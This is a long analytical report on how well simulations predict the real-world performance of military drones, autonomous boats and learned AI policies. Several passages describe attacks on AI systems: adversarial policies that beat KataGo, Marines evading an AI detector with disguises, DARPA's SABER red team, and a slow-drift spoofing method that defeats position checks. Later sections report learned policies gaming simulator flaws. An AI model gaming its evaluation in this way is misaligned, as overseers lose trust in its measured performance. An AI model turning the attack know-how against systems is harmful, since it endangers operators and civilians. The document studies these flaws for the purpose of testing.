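The evidence is strongest for the operator's mistake in June, because Manson cites a safety investigation and the Navy's statement is consistent with her account, and weakest for July. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters on either accident. The Pentagon described its testing as "competitive and iterative". Two people familiar with the matter said its Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million after the collision. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety and that the operator in the June accident was not its employee.

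Anduril responded to the press reports by saying "We do fail … a lot". It added that the failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests and that competitors had supplied the stories. This is a reasonable defence, because frequent failure is normal in developmental testing. But those thousands of tests cover many kinds of product, so judging Lattice at sea would require the number of comparable boat launches.

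A hardware-in-the-loop test could have caught the dock operator's mistake if it had included the real control console, the boat's own computer and an operator working under time pressure. Simulating only the autonomy software could not have caught it.

In July 2026 US forces used three Saronic Corsairs to strike the Bandar Abbas naval base in Iran, and a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). The same report says operators can drive a GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar. If people steered the boats, these missions tested the hulls, links and weapons much more than the autonomy.

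## Jamming, false navigation signals and broken data links

Electronic warfare uses radio energy to jam, deceive or detect an opponent's systems. It can leave an autonomous vehicle with no position estimate, or with a wrong one that looks reliable. It can also delay or block messages from the operator and other vehicles. A simulator can reproduce these effects without modeling every radio wave, but it must get their timing, location and duration roughly right because the software's response depends on them.

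### When a jammer overpowers a control link

In free space, with nothing in the way, the power a receiver picks up falls with the square of the distance. The ratio of jamming to signal at the receiver is therefore

J/S = (P_j G_j / P_s G_s) × (R_s / R_j)²

where P is the transmitted power, G is the antenna gain towards the receiver and R is the distance to the receiver. The subscript j stands for the jammer and s for the wanted signal.

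Suppose an operator controls a drone 5 km away with a 1-watt transmitter, and a 10-watt jammer is 2 km from the drone. With equal antennas, the jamming that reaches the drone is 10 × 2.5², or 62.5, times as strong as the operator's signal, a difference of about 18 decibels (dB). If the drone's radio can tolerate jamming ten times as strong as the signal (10 dB), the link fails here, but it would hold if the operator were closer to the drone than the jammer was. A simulator that cuts every link inside a fixed circle around the jammer can't reproduce this, because the jammer's reach depends on where the operator is.

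The formula also leaves out terrain. A hill that weakens the jamming by 20 dB turns the jammer's 18 dB advantage into a 2 dB disadvantage. If the hill weakens the operator's signal instead, the jammer's advantage rises to 38 dB. Near the ground, reflections can make received power fall with the fourth power of distance, which would give the jammer a 26 dB advantage in this example. The drone's antenna also receives better from some directions than others, so a banked turn can strengthen or weaken the link within a second.

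Receiver design matters as much as distance. If the radio hops among ten channels and the jammer has to cover them all, each channel gets a tenth of the jamming power, and the jammer's advantage drops to 8 dB. The operator can also adapt, for example by raising the transmitter's power to 10 watts, which recovers 10 dB but makes the operator easier to find. According to DefenseScoop, US Army officers back from supporting Ukraine say opponents can detect and target virtually every emission within minutes.

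### Lost and false positions

Satellite navigation (GNSS) is much easier to jam than a control link because the satellites are some 20,000 km away. A GPS signal reaches the ground with about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. By the free-space formula, a 1-watt jammer 10 km away produces a signal over 20,000 times as strong, which is enough to stop many civil receivers.

A drone that loses GNSS can estimate its position from its accelerometers and gyroscopes, but the error grows quickly. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after time t. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 km off after ten. A simulator that represents jamming by adding 20 metres of random error would roughly match the size of the error after one minute but greatly understate it after ten.

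Blackouts also outlast the jamming, because the receiver needs time to find the satellites again. If a drone spends 10 seconds of every minute in jamming and its receiver takes another 20 seconds to recover, the drone has no satellite position for half the flight. In a simulator that restores the position immediately, the drone would be without it for only one sixth of the flight.

Spoofing means transmitting imitation satellite signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. The receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the signal's arrival time, and an error of one microsecond changes that distance by 300 metres. A jammed receiver usually reports no position or a very uncertain one, but a spoofed receiver can report a false position with its usual small uncertainty, which gives the software no obvious sign of the error.

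Navigation software often guards against spoofing by rejecting any position too far from the one it predicted. Suppose the limit is 15 metres and a new position arrives every second. A sudden jump of 500 metres fails the check, but a spoofer who moves the false position by 1 metre a second can pass it every time, because the software updates its estimate with each false position before predicting the next. After about eight minutes, the drone is 500 metres off course. Software with this weakness would still pass a simulated test that includes only sudden jumps.

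### Late and missing messages

The simplest way to simulate a bad data link is to drop each message independently with a fixed probability. At 10% loss, the chance of losing ten given messages in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A drone that is sent ten messages a second would go a full second without receiving one about once in 30 years of flying.

Jamming and hills tend to cause losses in bursts. In the simplest version of a model Edgar Gilbert published in 1960, a link alternates between a good state, in which every message arrives, and a bad state, in which none do. If the bad state has a 1 in 20 chance of ending after each lost message, bursts average 20 messages, and 63% of them (0.95⁹) last at least ten. If good periods average 180 messages, the overall loss is still 10%, but a silence of a second or more now starts about every 32 seconds.

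Suppose the drone turns for home after five seconds without a message. If the link's behaviour didn't change, this would happen about once every four minutes under the burst model but practically never under independent losses. Testers who assumed independent losses could therefore approve the drone without ever seeing how it responds to a lost link. This mistake matters even more for swarms, because their members coordinate by exchanging messages.

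The burst model still spreads losses evenly over the flight, but jammers are usually placed near whatever they protect. A drone that receives everything for 45 minutes and nothing for the last five also loses 10% of its data on average, but it loses the link when it is looking for its target.

Some messages arrive late instead, for example because the radio has to resend them. If another vehicle is moving at 20 metres a second and its position report arrives two seconds late, the vehicle has moved 40 metres in the meantime. Software that uses the arrival time as the time of the report will treat the old position as current. A simulator that deletes messages but never delays them can't expose this fault.

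### Why live jamming tests are scarce

Live trials could check all these models, but US testers need permission to jam. The Department of Defense, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission all have approval processes for tests that interfere with GPS or communications, according to C4ISRNET. These processes exist because jamming can also disrupt civilian aircraft, radios and mobile phones. Many ranges also lack the equipment for jamming tests, and the best ranges are in heavy demand. Some vendors wait 12 to 18 months to book an Army range, according to Straight Arrow News' *Army wants drone testing to look more like Ukraine's battlefield*.

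Exercises therefore often leave jamming out. Defense One (2026) found that two prominent counter-drone events in 2025, T-REX in Indiana and FlyTrap in Germany, did not test it. The counter-drone training that CBS reporters watched soldiers do in April 2026 also included no jamming, partly because of the domestic restrictions (CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing*).

The need for secrecy also hinders outdoor testing, because anyone within range can record a wartime waveform. C4ISRNET also quotes a 2021 National Academies finding that most tests use old threat systems instead of modern ones that can change their behaviour in software.

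The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's commercial technology office, met several of these obstacles when it looked for somewhere to test attack drones. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of its autonomy projects, started scouting in the summer of 2024, and Ukraine was his first choice. "There's no better place in the world to test," he told C4ISRNET. But approval for Pentagon-sponsored tests there became increasingly unlikely, and other countries had restrictions similar to American ones. His team ended up at the Yukon Training Area in Alaska. Stockman reports in *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* that it was the only place the organisers could get permission to fly drones while soldiers jammed them.

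Access has since improved. In August 2026 the Army opened several ranges to companies without government contracts. It also scheduled a jamming event modelled on conditions in Ukraine for the week of 13 September at Camp Grayling, Michigan, according to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*. The event will probably be held every quarter (Military Times' *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026)).

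Engineers can run some tests without an outdoor range by feeding jamming into a receiver through a cable or putting the whole drone in a shielded chamber. Both methods avoid disturbing anyone or revealing a waveform, but the cable bypasses the antenna and neither method reproduces terrain. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes how the Army can impose repeatable losses of satellite and 4G/5G links on a unit during an exercise. Repeatable losses are useful for comparing two versions of the same software, but they can't show whether a real jammer would have broken the link.

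### American weapons and drones in Ukraine

The most detailed combat figures concern GPS-guided munitions. These fly to programmed coordinates and are much simpler than an autonomous drone, but they can lose the same satellite signals. A Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal describes confidential Ukrainian assessments written between autumn 2023 and April 2024:

| Weapon | Reported results |
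|---|---|
| Excalibur artillery shell | Over 50% hit in early 2023, under 10% several months later |
| JDAM guided bomb | Hit rate fell within weeks of its introduction in February 2023, lowest in July, over 60% for much of the year |
| GBU-39 bomb, dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90% hit |

JDAMs missed by 20 metres to 1.2 km in the first weeks after Russia began jamming them. An improved version arrived in May 2023, and Russian forces then increased their countermeasures.

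Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the Excalibur shell's success rate had dropped from 70% to 6% in six weeks, according to a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). This account gives a different starting rate from the previous one and possibly a faster decline, but both end below 10%.

The final Excalibur figure is uncertain because Ukrainian forces fired far fewer shells later in the period and didn't observe many of the impacts. If they had observed the impacts of 30 later shells and two had hit the target, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would be about 1% to 22%. Even 22% would be a steep fall. The Ukrainian assessment attributed the decline to GPS jamming, but guided shells from other countries also became less effective, and some of those don't use GPS. Jamming is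 still the most likely main cause for Excalibur, though something else may have contributed.

The GBU-39 shows that the effect of jamming depends heavily on the particular weapon. Ukrainian officials said a ground-launched version of the bomb was ineffective, and a Ukrainian report described in The Japan Times (2024) also found that its performance had declined under jamming. A simulator that applied the same jamming penalty to every GPS-guided bomb would be badly wrong for at least one of the two versions.

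None of these accounts gives a simulated hit rate for the same conditions, so they don't measure a sim-to-real gap. But they do show how quickly a validated simulator can go out of date. A simulator that matched Excalibur's results in early 2023 would have overestimated the weapon's results at least fivefold within months unless someone updated the simulated jamming. Accuracy can also recover, and JDAM and Excalibur are reportedly hitting their targets again after changes in technique (New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic*).

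The evidence on small American drones is weaker because it consists mostly of users' and executives' opinions. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that drones from US startups were expensive, glitchy and prone to going off course under Russian jamming. Hundreds of these drones came from the Californian company Skydio, whose chief executive, Adam Bry, conceded that every class of US drone had a poor reputation in Ukraine (Fornusek, in *WSJ: Small US-made drones perform poorly in Ukraine*). Executives said they hadn't anticipated the electronic warfare there, according to the Journal's text as reposted by Low (2024). If so, much of the failure came from gaps in what was tested, since a simulator can't predict the effects of jamming that it doesn't include.

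Some companies' drones reportedly did better. In *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine* (2024), AeroVironment objected to the Journal's report and claimed that thousands of its drones were completing missions under severe jamming, but it gave no success rate. Somerville (2024), a less self-interested source, reported in *American Drone Startup Notches Rare Victory in Ukraine* that Shield AI's drone had withstood jamming there that August. Ukraine then asked for hundreds of the company's systems, which suggests that the demonstration impressed people with a strong interest in judging it correctly.

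### The Alaska trials of 2025

DIU's trials in Alaska lasted four days in late June 2025. Five companies brought drones and radios, and most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory, according to C4ISRNET. AeroVironment and Dragoon, an Arizona startup, brought long-range attack drones designed to find and hit a target without GPS or an operator.

Neither AeroVironment's drone nor Dragoon's did well under jamming. AeroVironment's first failed to launch, and later one crashed into a mountain after soldiers blocked its navigation, narrowly missing a group of soldiers. Stockman reports that AeroVironment's prototype hit a target with GPS but never without it. Dragoon's drone had engine and then navigation trouble, and missed its targets until the last day, when it hit an armoured personnel carrier. The organisers counted this as a success even though it was the wrong vehicle.

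Emeneker told Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) that it was too early to say why the drones had underperformed, because jamming and software bugs were hard to separate. AeroVironment's results are the most informative because they include flights with and without GPS. They suggest that navigation is a serious weakness, but they come from a few flights of an experimental prototype with other faults. For Dragoon, the hit on the wrong vehicle is more worrying than the earlier misses, because such a mistake could kill friendly troops.

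The jamming also did not closely resemble the jamming in Ukraine. Soldiers from the 11th Airborne Division set up six jammers on a mountaintop, which had hardly any effect at first. C4ISRNET reports that much of the equipment was over 20 years old. On the second day the trial's focus shifted from control links to GNSS, which suited the equipment better, and by the fourth day the soldiers were using it more effectively. A run marked "jammed" on the first day could therefore have been much easier than one marked "jammed" on the fourth. To reproduce the trial in a simulator, testers would need a record of the interference that reached each drone, not just of when the jammers were on.

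The trial's clearest success was a small quadcopter from Neros, a Californian startup with an office in Ukraine. It hovered about 3 metres above the soldiers while its radio switched frequency each time they tried to jam it. A jammer that close should have had an enormous advantage by the free-space formula, so the radio's design or the jammers' weakness must have offset this. The flight is good evidence that the radio can evade these jammers, but not that it can evade a modern Russian one.

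### The DiSCO flight of 2026

L3Harris and Shield AI have tested the same electronic-warfare system in simulation and in flight, so it is an obvious candidate for comparing the two. L3Harris's DiSCO software combines radio measurements from several drones into a map of threats, and Shield AI's Hivemind autonomy software uses the map to choose a route. In February 2026, the companies tested the two programs together in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation. In March, L3Harris (2026) said that Hivemind had identified safe zones by itself and that live flights with real radio emitters would follow later in the year.

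The first flight test came within months. L3Harris (2026) announced in July that drones had detected and analysed threats on a live range, and that Hivemind, running aboard an L3Harris Green Wolf drone, had rerouted others through a safe zone without human input. This went further than the simulation because the software had to work in flight. However, L3Harris published no figures in either statement and no comparison between the two tests. It also didn't say how many flights the companies made, or whether anyone jammed the links that carried the threat data. If nobody did, the flight tested whether the drones could avoid a jammer they had already located, but not what they would do when jamming cut them off from the map.

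The companies could still turn the flight into a paired test if they had the emitters' true positions and powers from the range. They could compare how accurately DiSCO located each emitter, how long Hivemind took to change the route, and whether the new route stayed clear of the threat.

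## Opponents who adapt, deception and civilians

Testers can measure haze or soil, enter the values in a simulator and reuse them whenever the same conditions return, but opponents change their behaviour in response to the systems they face. A truck driver, for example, changes his habits when drones start finding trucks. A record of an opponent's behaviour therefore shows only how he acted against the systems he faced at the time, and the better a new system works, the sooner the model of him goes out of date. Jammer crews in Ukraine adapted in this way to GPS-guided shells.

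Even a model of a fixed opponent is hard to check. Campbell and Bolton (2005), in *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, described general agreement that validating such models is difficult, costly and rarely done well.

### Ways to represent people in a test

Testers can represent opponents and bystanders in five main ways:

| Method | Example | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
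| Script | A truck follows a set route | Whether a software change altered the result, since every run is the same | How the system copes with any reaction |
| Rule-based agent | The truck hides under the nearest trees when a drone comes close | Failures against reactions that the author foresaw | Failures against anything else |
| Model fitted to data | The truck moves as recorded trucks did | Failures against ordinary habits and mistakes | How drivers will respond to a new system |
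| Learned opponent | Software trains against the drone over many simulated runs | Weaknesses that no expert thought of | Tactics that its training never explored or the simulator doesn't allow |
| Live opponent | A soldier tries to get past the drone | Improvised tactics, including ones that use details missing from the simulator | How often rare failures occur, because trials are few |

Scripts and rules remain common because testers can inspect them. However, *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) says that writing them requires an in-depth understanding of the units, tactics and surroundings, and that the resulting agents are less adaptable than learned ones.

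Simulated opponents are also easy to predict. In 1997 the National Research Council's *Representing Human Behavior in Military Simulations* called for less predictable simulated forces so that trainees couldn't game the exercises. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) found that pilots still train against computer-generated opponents that act predictably. A policy trained in simulation can exploit that predictability too. If every simulated truck hides under the nearest trees, a drone can learn to wait there and score well, but it will do worse against a real driver who chooses different trees.

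Learned opponents often come from self-play, in which a policy improves by playing against copies of itself. Developers use it in simulated air combat as well as board games. It removes the need to write tactics by hand, but a policy and its copies tend to share blind spots.

### Exploitability

A system's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains over the result he could expect if both sides played perfectly. For a policy π,

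E(π) = max U(σ, π) − v

where U is the opponent's average result, the maximum is over all his possible policies σ, and v is his average result under perfect play by both sides.

Suppose a drone can watch one of two roads each night and catches any truck that takes the road it is watching. The drone's safest policy is to toss a coin, which lets the truck through half the time whatever its driver does, so v is 50%. Suppose recordings show drivers taking the north road on 90% of nights. A policy trained on a model of those drivers will watch the north road every night and catch 90% of the simulated trucks. Once the real drivers notice, they can take the south road and always get through. The policy's exploitability is 50 percentage points, the highest possible here, even though the model matched the recordings exactly. A tester who compared simulated scores would also have rejected the coin-tossing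 policy, which catches only 50%.

Most real contests are too complex for anyone to calculate the best response. Testers can instead train or recruit an attacker, and exploitability is at least as large as that attacker's gain. An attacker's failure is much weaker evidence, since a better attacker might succeed.

### The attack on superhuman Go programs

The clearest demonstration comes from the game of Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. They trained an attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program could run the copy's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights.

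The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attacker completely, so the team trained a second one against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 search steps per move, which the team estimated would make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. If the players swap colours equally often, perfect play gives each side 50%, so this win rate would put KataGo's exploitability at 47 points or more.

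The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, so neither KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents nor years of use by enthusiasts and professionals revealed the weakness. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning gave no warning either, typically staying above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

An enemy without a copy of a drone's software to practise on would find this kind of attack harder, but might still manage it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The trained attacking program did poorly against programs it hadn't practised against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Capturing a drone and copying its software would therefore still give an enemy a considerable advantage.

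Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The percentages below are the attackers' win rates:

| Defence | Attackers already known | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding examples of the ring trap to KataGo's training | The original attacker did badly | 91% with a different trick at 512 search steps; 65% with a ring at 4,096 |
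| Nine rounds of training attackers and defenders in turn | Usually under 5% for the latest attacker in the defender's training | 81% at 512 steps; 4% at 4,096 |
| Replacing the type of neural network | 2.5% at 512 steps | 78% at 65,536 steps |

The defences made attacks harder, and the fall from 81% to 4% shows that extra search sometimes helps a lot. But defenders that beat their training opponents could still lose to new ones. Another attacker, from the last of the nine rounds, won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 steps.

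Other results look better but come from weaker tests. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a mixed network design to reduce the ring attack's chance of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, so nobody had trained an attacker against the new design.

Finding attacks also takes the defender a lot of computing. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less. It searches for situations where a policy fails, with no need to train an attacker.

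Results from attacks on Go programs can't provide a failure rate for military systems. The attackers in Go could lose thousands of games without consequence, while an enemy may lose a crew with each experiment. But an enemy isn't confined to a fixed set of legal moves, as an attacker in Go is.

A wargame tournament will offer a related test from December 2026 to April 2027, when US service members and others will play against an adaptive AI opponent in simulations involving drone swarms and carrier groups (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). The tournament could show how exploitable the AI is if the organisers let players repeat scenarios and share tricks. If each player gets only one game, the results would mostly measure how well the AI plays against people who haven't studied it.

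### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known military example is a story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch it without being detected.

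All eight Marines evaded the camera, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree he was holding. The system missed them because it had learned to recognise walking people, and they no longer looked like walking people.

The story is thinly documented, resting on what Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre. The press versions repeat Scharre's book, though one of them, WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), gives the distance as 300 yards instead of 300 metres. These accounts don't give a detection rate for Marines who walked normally that day, so they can't show how much of the failure came from the disguises and how much from a weak detector. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

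The story is still a believable example of how people find weaknesses, and it comes from a named official who knew the programme. Adding somersaults and boxes to the training data would fix those particular failures, much as KataGo's developer added examples of the ring trap, but the next group of Marines could try something else.

### Decoys, camouflage and SABER

Decoys and camouflage exploit the same weakness with less effort, because one soldier can set out many decoys. Suppose a detector identifies 90% of real tanks and mistakes 80% of decoys for tanks. If the enemy has 10 tanks and 30 decoys, the detector reports 33 tanks, of which 24 (73%) are decoys. A test with no decoys would record the same 90% detection rate but none of these false reports.

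A simulated decoy also has to appear to each sensor as the real decoy would. An inflatable tank may fool a daylight camera from above but be too cold to fool an infrared one. The simulated decoy will be too convincing if the simulator wrongly gives it a warm engine, and too easy to reject if the simulator leaves out a heater that the enemy would add.

Simulation can overstate the effect of deception as well as understate it. An adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a neural network misidentify an object, may fail outdoors because of dirt, distance or viewing angle. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratories, where the researchers controlled the data and could examine the system's inner workings. The results may not carry over to military operations.

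DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme aims to find out. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. The team can combine physical tricks, attacks on the AI, hacking and electronic warfare. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said earlier work had focused too much on the AI model and too little on the sensors, data links and surroundings.

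The plan has two nine-month exercises, with four experiments in each, according to Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In the first exercise, the red team tries to reduce a ground vehicle's average speed. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail reconnaissance or strike missions. SABER scores the red team by

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

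where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the normalized time and cost of producing the attack, and the weights θ add up to one. The target is a 20% rise in R by the third experiment.

R can rise even if the attacks do no more damage. Suppose the weights are equal, T and C are both 1, and an attack cuts a vehicle's speed to 60% of normal. If the red team then halves the time it needs, R rises by 24%, although the vehicle is no slower than before. R is useful for judging the red team, but a commander deciding whether to use the vehicle also needs P on its own.

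SABER probably won't produce results for some time. BAE Systems' contract became public in February 2026, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract in May. If the schedule started with Kitware's announcement, the first exercise would end around mid-2027.

### Civilians

Civilians usually aren't trying to defeat the system, but testers know even less about how they will behave than about how opponents will. Testers can rarely film a street under shelling and then find out who everyone was and what they were doing. Peacetime traffic recordings are easier to get, but they show people commuting and shopping. AFCEA's *Representing Humans Proves Problematic* describes efforts to model how people from different cultures react and to put the results in a shared database. Such a database might help testers model ordinary behavior, but peacetime habits may be a poor guide to how a family drives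 when fleeing an attack.

People's behaviour in a war zone is also ambiguous. A man who runs from a drone may be a fighter or a frightened civilian, and a long tool over a farmer's shoulder may look like a rifle. Several cars driving close together without lights could be a military convoy or neighbours leaving town. Analysts often can't settle such cases from combat footage. If they label a person as a fighter from the same images the detector used, their agreement with the detector doesn't show that either is right.

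Displaced traffic makes false identification worse even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose the detector flags 90% of military trucks and 1% of civilian vehicles:

| Daily traffic | Military trucks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 military, 1,000 civilian | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 50 military, 5,000 civilian, after people flee | 45 | 50 | 53% |
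| The same, but overloaded vans raise the civilian error rate to 3% | 45 | 150 | 77% |

A simulator with peacetime traffic would predict the figures in the first row, however many times testers ran it. Testers should therefore report both the false identification rate and the expected number of civilians flagged per day for several assumed mixes of traffic and behaviour, including unfavourable ones.

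### Can role-players and red teams fill the hole?

One reply is that live people can supply what simulated ones lack, and this is a good argument in the case of opponents. In one day, the Marines apparently found weaknesses that six days of data collection had missed. Live opponents also test the real sensors.

But a red team that finds nothing hasn't shown that a system is safe. Strong players apparently never exposed the weakness in KataGo in years of play, though trained software found it. Testers will probably do best using automated search to find possible attacks and people to try them outdoors. The red team also needs to practise against the exact version that will enter service, since an enemy may have months to study it.

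Role-players are much less help with civilians. They know nobody will shoot at them, and they usually follow the testers' instructions, so their behaviour is partly scripted. Tests also use few of them. If 40 role-players drive past and the drone flags none of them, the result rules out only false identification rates above about 7%, with 95% confidence. On the refugee road, a 7% rate would mean 350 civilian vehicles wrongly flagged every day, and even that limit holds only if refugees look and drive like the role-players.

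## How learned policies exploit simulator errors

Training a policy in a simulator tends to lead it to states where the simulator's errors raise its score, because the optimizer, the program that adjusts the policy, keeps whatever scores well. Hand-written software runs into simulator errors only by chance. Attackers used a similar search to beat the Go program KataGo, trying moves until they found some that it misjudged, but the weakness that training finds may be in the simulator.

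### How a small error becomes a habit

Suppose a simulator draws treetops but lets a drone fly through them unharmed. A hand-written autopilot that keeps 5 metres from every tree is unaffected by this error. A policy that is learning to follow a truck starts out flying almost at random. In 1% of its early runs it passes through a treetop, keeps the truck in view and scores better than usual, so the optimizer makes the actions in those runs slightly more likely. The next batch includes more flights through treetops, which also score well. After enough rounds the drone takes this shortcut in 80% of runs, and outdoors most of those flights would end in a crash.

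The simulator's error does not change during training, but it could distort the success rate by at most 1 point early on and by up to 80 points at the end.

A guarantee about a trained policy therefore has to cover the simulator's worst errors as well as its typical ones. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds how much a policy's performance can change between simulator and reality, on condition that the simulator's error is small in every state and for every action. In a simple version of such a bound, the simulated next state differs from the real one with probability at most ε, whatever the state and action. Over T steps, the simulated and real success rates can then differ by at most

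1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε at 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 9.5 percentage points. In the treetops, however, ε is close to 1, so the bound is useless even if the simulator is nearly perfect everywhere else.

### Picking the best of a hundred policies

Even small simulator errors can mislead engineers who are choosing among many policies. Suppose 100 policies all truly succeed 60% of the time, and the simulated score of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the best-scoring policy appears to succeed about 72% of the time. With 10,000 policies, the best would appear to succeed about 79% of the time, although its true success rate would still be 60%.

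Running the winner again helps only if the errors came from chance. With 96 runs per policy, chance alone would produce a standard error of 5 points. If that explains the winner's score, a fresh set of runs would bring it back to about 60%. But if the simulator inflates this policy's score, for example because the policy flies low and the simulated wind near the ground is too weak, the score will stay at 72% however many runs the engineers add.

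Usually some policies really are better than others. If the true success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner appears to succeed about 78% of the time but actually succeeds about 69%. The engineers are right to pick it, but half of its apparent lead is not real.

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this kind of overestimate "simulation optimization bias". It shows that a bound on a related error shrinks as training uses more random samples of the simulator's settings, although extra samples can't remove a mistake that every setting shares. According to *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026), simply mixing real data with simulated data will fail when the simulated data are badly biased. Its own method uses simulated data to reduce the random error in estimates made from real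 data, without trying to correct the simulator.

### The robots that slid along walls

The best-measured example comes from indoor robots. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues trained nine navigation policies in the Habitat simulator for 500 million steps each. The policies differed in their sensors and training simulator settings. Each had to stop within 20 cm of a given point.

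The team then built three obstacle layouts from cardboard boxes in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, and scanned each layout to make a virtual copy. Each policy drove five routes per layout, three times on a real wheeled robot and three times in the virtual copy. Half of the 810 runs were on the real robot, and these took about 40 hours.

In the Habitat simulator's original settings, all but one of the policies succeeded almost every time. On the real robot, their success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls it hit, while the real one stopped when its bump sensor touched something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall. Some policies had learned to exploit this and scored better than the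 best valid route would have.

The team tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning sliding off and leaving out the movement errors raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.84.

This is good evidence that one wrong collision rule can make a simulated ranking nearly useless, but the correlation of 0.84 is probably too high. The team chose the settings and calculated the correlation with the same nine policies in the same room, so the selection effect applies to the simulator too. With only nine policies, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.97 even without the selection effect. Real robots also make movement errors, so the fact that zero error worked best suggests that the simulated errors were unrealistic.

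Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". Their own scores are less clear-cut. The table averages them by how the policies trained, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both success and short routes:

| Test | Three policies trained with sliding | Six policies trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual room, sliding on | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Virtual room, sliding off | 0.57 | 0.50 |
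| Real room | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Virtual homes and offices, sliding on | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Virtual homes and offices, sliding off | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The original simulator settings overstated the performance of policies trained with sliding by 0.16, compared with 0.08 for those trained without it, but the policies trained with sliding still did slightly better on the real robot. They had also trained without movement errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. In simulated furnished buildings, which have far more obstacles, they lost nearly half their score when sliding was turned off. A habit learned from a simulator error can thus do little harm in an open room but greatly reduce performance in a cluttered one, though the team used a real robot only in the open room.

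*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) later adopted this fix, turning sliding off so that its agents could not exploit it.

### Cases from simulated evolution

Engineers saw this behaviour long before modern neural networks, in programs that repeatedly copy the best-scoring designs with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results from such programs.

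The example closest to military work dates from 1997, when Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected slow progress, but almost at once he got nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The software was braking so violently that the number for the force grew too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

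In another case, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that swam impossibly fast by twitching small body parts. His simulator moved everything forward in short time steps with the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during a step. For a limb on a springy joint, this multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω is the frequency of the swing in radians per second and Δt is the length of the step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a limb that swings once every two seconds gains about 10% in energy per second, which is easy to overlook. A limb that twitches five times a second gains about 10% per step. Ordinary movements would have made the simulator look sound, and evolution favoured the movements for which it was not.

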